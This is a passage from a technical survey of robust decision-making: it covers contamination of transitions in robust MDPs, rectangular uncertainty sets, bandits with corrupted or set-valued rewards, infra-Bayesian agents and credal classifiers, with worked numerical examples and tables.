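| Contamination can move the agent only to a neighboring square | 81.8 | between 86 and 87 |

If q can be any distribution, it can send the agent over the cliff from anywhere. Staying inland then gives no protection, and the longer route only adds steps at which the agent might fall. The robust agent therefore walks along the edge, just as it would under the nominal model. It chooses the inland route only if contamination cannot move it far in one step. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) includes this kind of limit in its definition of a robust MDP, allowing only distributions over the possible successors of each state and action.

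Another way to make the agent cautious is to let R vary. If action a has contamination level R(a), contamination lowers its value by

γR(a)(E_P V − min V),

so the agent loses more by choosing actions that it understands less well. Suppose a familiar action has R = 0.01 and leads to an expected value of 95, while a new one has R = 0.10 and leads to 100, and their immediate rewards are equal. If the worst state has a value of 0, the next state is worth 94.05 after the familiar action and 90 after the new one, before discounting. The agent chooses the familiar action. If the worst state has a value of 80, the figures are 94.85 and 98, and the agent tries the new action. The choice changes when the worst state is worth 45. With the same R for both actions, the agent would always choose the new one.

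### One doubt about the whole environment

An agent may instead have a single doubt of weight ε about its entire model of the environment. It then applies the lower-expectation formula only once, to the total reward of each policy. The worst-case term in the formula is the lowest expected total reward that the policy would get in any environment.

If the contamination covers rewards as well as transitions, the environment might give the lowest possible reward at every step under any policy. Every policy then has the same worst outcome, so the agent chooses the same policy as it would without contamination, and its effective horizon stays at 100 steps for every ε below 1.

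For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 can take a reward of 1 now or wait 50 steps for a reward of 2. All other rewards are 0, the lowest possible reward.

| | Take 1 now | Wait for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 5% contamination of each transition | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5% doubt about the whole environment | 0.95 | 1.15 |

The agent waits if it has no doubt or doubts the environment as a whole, but takes the reward of 1 immediately if it doubts each transition. The same formula can therefore lead to opposite choices, and a statement such as "my model has a 5% chance of being wrong" is not enough to decide between them.

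Some of the contrast remains when the agent is sure of the immediate reward and doubts only what comes later. Taking the immediate reward is then worth 1 in every environment, and the agent stops waiting when ε exceeds about 17%. If it doubts each transition separately, it stops waiting when R exceeds about 0.4%.

### Small doubts over many steps

Contamination of each transition has a large effect because small probabilities accumulate over many steps. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one contaminated transition in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep this chance at 5%, the contamination rate would have to be about 0.05% per step.

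| R | Chance of contamination within 100 steps | Effective horizon for γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon for γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 91 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 17 | 20 |
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 9 | 10 |

The effective horizon is always below 1/R, however patient the agent is. With R = 0.01, it can never reach 100 steps.

Contamination levels that are harmless in estimation can therefore be extreme in planning. Huber's estimator loses little accuracy on clean data by guarding against 5% contamination, but a planner that guards against 5% contamination of each transition may give up far more of its expected reward. If the delayed reward in the example were 20 instead of 2, waiting would be worth 12.1 under the nominal model, but the robust agent would still take the immediate reward of 1. A few bad readings have little effect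 on an estimate because the good ones outweigh them, whereas one bad transition can put the agent in the worst state, and it must make its later decisions from there.

The meaning of R also depends on the length of a step. If a designer makes a controller act ten times as often without changing R, contamination becomes about ten times as frequent in real time. The meaning of Huber's ε similarly depends on the number of readings.

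### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

Rectangular sets allow combinations of errors that could not occur together. Iyengar illustrates this with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones. The agent learns at the first step whether a drawn ball is green, and at the second step what color it is. The same urn determines the probabilities at both steps, but a rectangular set lets the opponent use a different urn at each step. If the urn may hold from 0 to 60 blue balls, the probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that it is exactly 1/3.

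A related complaint is that the opponent can change the transition probabilities every time the agent returns to a state, while the real probabilities may be fixed. Iyengar proved that this freedom does not change the worst-case value of a stationary policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that it does not change the best guarantee either, with discounting and an infinite horizon, because a fixed choice is already optimal for the opponent, as it was in Huber's test.

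Iyengar remarks that an agent facing fixed probabilities could learn from experience, and so should not use a stationary policy. With the sets that he and Nilim and El Ghaoui used, learning cannot improve the guarantee, because no policy beats the stationary one against the worst fixed probabilities. Learning can still increase the actual reward if the true probabilities are more favorable than the worst case.

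The opponent's information matters more in some problems. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second has these probabilities reversed. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays nothing, and both lead back to the start. For γ = 0.9, the agent can guarantee these totals:

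| What the opponent may do | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| Choose p after seeing each action | 0 |
| Choose any p from 0 to 1 before each action | 2.37 |
| Fix p at either 0 or 1 before the start | 4.29 |

If the opponent sees the action first, it always sends the agent to the bad state. Researchers call such sets (s,a)-rectangular, because the opponent chooses separately for each state and action. If the opponent has to choose before the action, the agent can toss a coin and reach the good state half the time. These sets are s-rectangular, since the opponent chooses separately only for each state. If p must be 0 or 1 and cannot change, the agent learns it from the first outcome and chooses correctly from then on, so the best policy depends on the agent's history. If the opponent could also fix p at ½, the guarantee would fall back to 2.37, because both actions would be equally good and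 learning p would not help.

If contamination can move the agent to any state, the same state is worst after every action, so it makes no difference whether the opponent sees the action. Limiting the opponent to s-rectangular sets therefore does not make this kind of contamination less pessimistic.

Iyengar measured how much pessimism reduced reward in three simulated problems of deciding when to stop a random process. The processes had 100 or 200 states and lasted 10 or 20 steps, and the sets were Kullback–Leibler balls around estimated transition probabilities. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy's reward was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's when the estimates were exactly right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states. These results show that rectangular sets need not reduce reward very much, but they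 are weak evidence about contamination over long horizons because the three problems were short and used Kullback–Leibler balls.

### The cost of giving up rectangularity

An analyst could avoid impossible combinations by using a set that links the transition probabilities of different states, but then even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be impractical. Grand-Clément proves this with a map of n towns connected by one-way roads. The agent makes no choices and receives 1 whenever it is in its home town. The opponent chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of all roads into a town must add up to 1, as must those of all roads out of it. The condition on incoming roads links the towns, so the set is not rectangular.

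The opponent wants to keep the agent away from home, but the condition limits the average time between visits to n steps. The agent's total is therefore at least 1/(1−γⁿ). The opponent can reduce it to this value only if some round trip visits every town once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a vast class of other problems that have no known fast method. Finding the agent's worst-case total is therefore at least as hard.

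With a rectangular set, the extra computation is modest. In Iyengar's experiments with random problems, robust dynamic programming needed about as many iterations as ordinary dynamic programming, but it took roughly twice as long with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000. Contamination with the same R everywhere adds no work, because the planner only has to change the discount factor.

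Some researchers look for sets between these extremes. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that an earlier hardness proof used sets with many linear constraints, whereas its own sets have only one constraint covering all states. Grand-Clément also discusses "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit the number of deviations from the nominal model. If the agent can see when a deviation happens, it can add the number of remaining deviations to the state and use dynamic programming again.

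Wang and colleagues developed an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and searching for the transition probabilities under which it performs worst. It approaches the best policy even for sets that are not rectangular, if each search is accurate enough. But that search can still be NP-hard.

Recent work often keeps the rectangular form. For example, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for agents that may face disturbances after training. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in some sense, the weakest assumption that preserves the convenient properties of ordinary MDPs.

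Whether a rectangular set is realistic depends on the source of the uncertainty. Iyengar compares two networks with uncertain link delays. In road traffic, a driver takes so long to return to the same junction that the delays may well have changed, so a rectangular set is reasonable. In a data network, a message can return to the same node before the delays have had time to change, so a rectangular set, which lets them vary freely between visits, may be too pessimistic.

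## Learning and acting when no single model is true

The robust planner in the previous section started with a known set of models, but a learner has to find the right set while it acts. Its actions determine which data it sees, its mistakes reduce its reward, and the environment may respond to what it does. Data may also help less than usual, because a set can represent something the learner cannot model at all, and such a set stays wide however much data arrives.

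The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose distribution depends on the arm. The learner's regret is the expected total reward from always picking the best arm minus the expected total it collects. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero. Many standard algorithms are optimistic. They estimate each arm's mean from past rewards, add a bonus that shrinks as they try the arm more often, and pick the arm with the highest sum.

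### Bandits with contaminated rewards

Suppose the learner receives the true reward but sees only a report of it, which is wrong with probability ε. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for normal rewards and lets the wrong reports take any value. In one of its simulations, three arms have means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and 1% of the reports are wrong. The wrong reports centre on 10 for the two worse arms and on −20 for the best one. The average report is then 0.99 for the arm with mean 0.9 and 0.79 for the best arm, so a learner that relies on sample means prefers the wrong arm.

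Wrong reports can do more harm when a learner chooses which data to collect than they do in an ordinary sample. A statistician with 1,000 readings can use the others to limit the effect of one misplaced decimal point, but a learner that sees −1,000 on its first try of the best arm may never try that arm again, and so never collect the readings that would correct the mistake. According to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), an adversary can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, once the total corruption exceeds the order of log T.

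The usual remedy is to replace the sample mean with a robust estimate. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, use Huber's estimator and add a faster version that updates the estimate as rewards arrive. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, use trimmed means, which discard a fraction α of the rewards at each end. Agrawal and colleagues use the median because it has the smallest worst-case bias.

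Contamination causes some bias that none of these estimators can remove. Wrong reports can make two arms look identical if their means differ by no more than twice the median's worst bias. This limit is 0.13 standard deviations for ε = 0.05 and 0.28 for ε = 0.1. If ε is 0.05 and wrong reports hide a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the learner behaves the same way whichever arm is better, so in at least one of the two cases it picks the worse arm at least half the time. In that case, its regret averages at least 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, and more data cannot reduce this rate.

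For arms further apart, Agrawal and colleagues proved a lower bound. For large T, any algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind must try a worse arm at least about

log T / D

times when the contamination is at its most harmful. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions in a least favorable pair. The nominal models are the arm's own distribution and a normal distribution with the best arm's mean, and the pair has the form that Huber found in 1965. The bound gives these minimum numbers of tries:

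| Difference between the means | Clean reports | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 log T | 3.9 log T |
| 0.2 | 50 log T | about 700 log T |
| 0.1 | 200 log T | a fixed share of T |

Contamination thus doubles the number of pulls needed to reject a clearly worse arm, but multiplies it by 14 when the means differ by 0.2. The CRIMED algorithm reaches the bound as T grows, for any ε below ½, if the mean of every worse arm differs from the best mean by more than the limit.

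Niss and Tewari allow a stronger adversary, who knows all past and future rewards and sees the learner's choice before deciding what to report. If an arm's rewards have spread σ and the learner has tried it n times by round t, their trimmed mean misses the true mean by at most

σ/(1−2α) × [√(4 log t / n) + 4α√(6 log t)]

with high probability. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. With α = 0.05 and t = 1,000, the second contributes about 1.4σ, more than 20 times the median's worst bias, so the guarantee is very loose. It also relies on a restriction that the adversary may never corrupt more than a share ε of any arm's reports so far. With ε = 0.05, the first 19 reports from every arm must therefore be clean, which protects the learner when it is most vulnerable. Niss and Tewari had online surveys in mind, and they cite estimates that 2–30% of participants on one platform give low-quality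 answers.

The unavoidable error can be much larger when rewards are not normally distributed. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state from experience, and constructs two decision processes whose contaminated rewards look identical although their values differ by order √ε. For example, suppose one reward is always 0 and another is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, contamination can make 10s as frequent in the first as in the second, which hides the difference between their true means of 0 and 0.1. If the rewards were normal with the same standard deviation of about 1, contamination could hide a difference of at most 0.025. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses a trimmed mean, adjusted because the number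 of corrupted samples is random.

A model can also fail because its assumed formula for the average loss is wrong, even when the feedback is accurate. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) considers learners that see a description of the situation before they choose. It uses one rate for corrupted feedback and another for errors in the formula, since a robust mean does not correct a wrong formula.

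### Hypotheses that are sets

Each arm in a contaminated bandit still has a true mean. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) drops this assumption. A hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, an opponent picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set and may use everything that has happened so far. The learner knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true. Unlike in a contaminated bandit, the learner observes the reward it actually receives. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

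In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day. The average number of trips on one road and the average combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable, and drivers may react abruptly to small changes in the lights. A hypothesis therefore specifies the two averages and leaves the split open. Ordinary bandit theory would require a fixed distribution for each setting of the lights, while adversarial bandit theory would require either few settings or a reward that depends on them in a regular way.

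Let V be the highest lower expectation of the reward that any arm has under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret is

T × V − expected total reward,

where the opponent makes the total as small as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy's algorithm achieves regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, when linear equations for the expected outcome define the sets. A contamination neighborhood has this form if the outcome reveals which rewards were contaminated, because the share of clean rewards and their distribution are then fixed and the rest is free. If the learner sees only the rewards, inequalities define the neighborhood. Kosoy found that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

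V is a low benchmark. Suppose the average reward may vary from round to round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. V is then 0.4, so a learner that collects 0.4 per round has no regret even if the first arm would have averaged 0.7 throughout. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, accept this because in some robust decision processes, any learner's regret against the usual benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

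### The truth must lie in one of the sets

Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis true if the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the set the hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm, whatever has happened before. The learner therefore does not need an exact description of its environment. A household robot, for example, could have precise models of how objects move and wide sets of distributions for how people behave.

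Exact models are especially hard to find when the environment contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns well against the whole class may fall outside that class, so if both players use such strategies, at least one faces an opponent that its models exclude.

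Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a wide set may contain a narrow one. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis gets at least about as much reward as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. In the example with two arms, suppose the learner also considers the hypothesis that the first arm always gives an average reward of 0.7. If that hypothesis is true, the learner's average reward must approach 0.7. A learner that considers only the wide sets need not do this well.

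If the environment lies in none of the sets, the regret bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy's algorithm discards hypotheses that conflict with the data, and it may discard them all. A designer could add a hypothesis that allows every distribution. That hypothesis is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

A designer can prepare for a hypothesis that is slightly wrong by widening its sets. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the actual distributions are always within total variation distance δ of the sets in some hypothesis. Widening the sets by δ makes this hypothesis true and lowers its guarantee by at most δ per round. Over T rounds, the learner then loses at most δT in addition to its usual regret.

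Other researchers get a similar bound with ordinary models by adding a term proportional to T and to the distance between the environment and the models. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires the models to be about equally accurate everywhere, whereas realistic approximations are often inaccurate in particular regions. A hypothesis made of sets can be narrow where the designer trusts the model and wide elsewhere.

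### Finding the set while acting

Appel and Kosoy's estimation method works like a prediction market. The algorithm forecasts the outcomes of every arm, and a bettor for each hypothesis bets against the forecasts that its hypothesis excludes. If the hypothesis is true and the forecasts are far outside its sets, the bettor makes a profit on average. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens, so no bettor can profit for long, and the forecasts must come close to the sets of every true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the sum of the expected squared Hellinger distances is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1−δ, however many rounds there are.

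A forecast inside the right set can still be too high. If a true hypothesis allows any average reward of 0.7 or more and the arm's average is 0.8, a constant forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but wrong. An additional bettor therefore makes money whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward.

The algorithm picks each arm at random from a probability distribution. It looks for a distribution that keeps regret small under every hypothesis that playing those arms would barely distinguish from the forecast. Appel and Kosoy use the decision-estimation coefficient to measure how well this can work. For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

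### Which robust bandits are tractable

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak identified a class of robust bandits that a learner can handle in polynomial time. The arms x and the outcomes y each form a ball, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis restricts the expected outcome by equations of the form

Cy + Bx + d = 0.

The equations may leave some directions of y free for the opponent to choose. A further condition keeps the solutions from being nearly tangent to the surface of the outcome ball.

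In a simple version of the algorithm, the learner uses an ellipsoid to describe the combinations of arm and average outcome seen so far. It picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid and plays it for n rounds. If the average outcome over those rounds lies inside the ellipsoid, the reward was close to V or better. If it lies outside, the learner may have received much less than V, and it enlarges the ellipsoid. This happens only about log n times. The regret is of order n + T/√n, or T^(2/3) for the best choice of n.

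A faster version changes arms as soon as the outcomes depart too far from what the ellipsoid predicts, instead of waiting for a fixed number of rounds. This lowers the regret to order √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the authors' notes. Neither version needs to learn the whole set, because ignorance of directions that the opponent never uses adds no regret.

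Small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. All the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so this is a natural case.
- The arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces.
- The equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis's parameters together.

In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. A fast learning algorithm would also solve this planning problem, so learning is at least as hard. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard. With only a few arms, these obstacles disappear, because ordinary algorithms for adversarial bandits are fast and achieve regret of order √T.

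### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel began to develop in 2020, extends the use of credal sets to agents that update their beliefs and plan ahead. An agent that updates by the generalized Bayes rule can end up abandoning its earlier plan. The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this by having the agent also keep, for each member of the set, the expected payoff of its plan in the cases that did not occur.

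In the earlier plan, the agent looks at the first of the two coins with unknown dependence, then pays 0.4 for a ticket on heads for the second. Again, p is the probability of two heads. After the first coin lands heads, buying the ticket contributes p − 0.2 to the plan's expected payoff, and the unrealized case of tails contributes 0.3 − p, so the total is 0.1 for every p. If the agent declines, the total is just 0.3 − p, which can be as low as −0.2. The agent therefore buys the ticket as planned.

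Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems without lasting states. In four ordinary bandits, with a single distribution as its belief, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then tested it on a bandit with two arms, whose probabilities of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, within 0.3–0.7 for the first arm and 0.4–0.8 for the second. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Each classical agent assumed that each arm's probability was fixed at one end of its range, and some chose the first arm, risking an expected reward of only 0.3. This is weak evidence for using sets of distributions, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed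 probabilities would also choose the second arm.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. One box contains 1, and another contains 10 only if a predictor expects the agent not to take the first box. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It chose optimally, taking only the second box when the accuracy exceeded 55% and both boxes when it was lower.

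The most informative experiment used two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a safe world, that is all that can happen. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets, which are measured against an agent that knows the true world, imply that this happens in 1% of pulls and that each run has 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent put safe and risky worlds into one set, while the two Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to a risky world. One, the greedy agent, always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from the agent's beliefs and acts on it.

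| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
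| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. A moderately cautious prior would also have helped. The trapped arm's average reward in a risky world is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, so a Bayesian that knows which arm is which avoids it if the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. When worlds were mostly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept choosing the worse arm, and its median regret was close to 40, the maximum for a safe world. Always pulling the arm that is better in safe worlds would have given lower average regret, about 0.01 × 960 = 9.6, even with the catastrophes included.

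Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But by Appel and Kosoy's definition, the agent has no regret when it avoids the dangerous arm, even though that arm gives more reward in a safe world, because 0.3 per round is the most it can guarantee over a set that contains both safe and risky worlds. If safe and risky worlds were separate hypotheses, a learner with low regret would have to approach 0.7 per round in a safe world, so it would have to test the dangerous arm. The probability of seeing no catastrophe in a risky world falls to 5% only after about 300 pulls, and each of those pulls loses about 10 on average in such a world. Whether the agent takes this risk therefore depends on which possibilities the designer puts in the same set.

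### Credal sets that shrink with data

A supervised learner also uses data to find a set, but its predictions do not affect which examples it sees. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published such a method in October 2026. To classify a new case, it counts similar training examples, giving more weight to closer ones. If the total weight is e and the estimated class probabilities are p̂, the learner keeps every distribution p with

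D(p̂, p) ≤ log(1/α)/e,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α is a chosen level of plausibility. It then takes the range of probabilities for each class. With α = 0.1 and an estimate of 10% for some class, the range is 0.4% to 40% for e = 10 and 8% to 12% for e = 1,000. The set therefore widens for unfamiliar cases and shrinks as similar examples accumulate.

Every mixture (1−ε)p̂ + εH also satisfies the formula if ε is at most 1 − α^(1/e), so the credal set always contains one of Huber's contamination neighborhoods. For α = 0.1, this bound on ε is 21% with e = 10 and 0.2% with e = 1,000. Here ε measures a shortage of evidence and shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, whereas in Huber's theory and in robust bandits, more data does not make the sets narrower.

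The decision rule protects against rare large losses as well as errors in p̂. It targets the conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst fraction τ of losses. The learner counts only losses above a threshold and minimizes their highest expected value over the credal set. With α = 1 and τ = 1, it predicts p̂. With τ = 1 and a smaller α, it minimizes the worst-case expected loss over the set, and as τ approaches 0, it guards against the worst outcome the set allows. Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under changed conditions, and in reinforcement learning, and lowered average performance only slightly.

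### Which tools of robust statistics carry over

Limiting the influence of one observation works in contaminated bandits, where the learner uses a robust mean for each arm, but it is dangerous when extreme rewards are real. In the risky world above, the trapped arm gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls, so its median reward is 1 and a learner that relies on medians would ignore the 1% chance of losing 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak's learner uses ordinary averages. The outcomes lie in a ball, which already limits each one's effect, and a trimmed average might not satisfy the equations that hold for the expected outcome.

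Huber's least favorable pair also carries over to contaminated bandits, where it determines how often a learner must try a worse arm. Robust bandits have no such pair in general, because the learner must separate many hypotheses and chooses which arm supplies the evidence. Even in ordinary tests, contamination neighborhoods generally lack fixed least favorable distributions when there are three or more hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy proved a weaker result for robust bandits, that the search for the forecast that makes learning hardest can be limited to forecasts with a single distribution for each arm. This simplifies their proofs, but the learner's hypotheses remain sets.

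In a contaminated bandit, the learner must still know a limit on ε. Agrawal and colleagues proved that without one, valid confidence intervals for an arm's mean are impossible. If the learner assumes 10% contamination when the true level is 5%, it treats arms 0.2 standard deviations apart as indistinguishable, although enough data would separate them. If it assumes too little, it may reject the best arm with unjustified confidence. In a robust bandit with a few arms, the designer can instead include the same neighborhoods at several levels of ε as separate hypotheses. The learner's reward then approaches the guarantee for the smallest level whose hypothesis is true, even if the learner never identifies that level. This works because the learner sees the rewards it receives, which a learner in a contaminated bandit does not.

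Huber's test did not need contamination to be independent, because the same distribution was the worst choice after every history. Robust bandits keep the underlying condition that, given the past, each outcome's distribution must lie in the set for the chosen arm. Contaminated bandits also need a limit on corruption for each arm. Otherwise, an adversary who may corrupt 1% of 10,000 reports in any way can corrupt the first 100 from the best arm, and a learner that trusts its data may largely give up on that arm after about 18 tries if it looks one standard deviation worse.

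Actions with lasting effects are a problem even without an adversary. If one choice can permanently lower the reward of every arm, a credal set that was right in the early rounds becomes wrong once that choice is made. A set wide enough to be right throughout guarantees only the lower reward.
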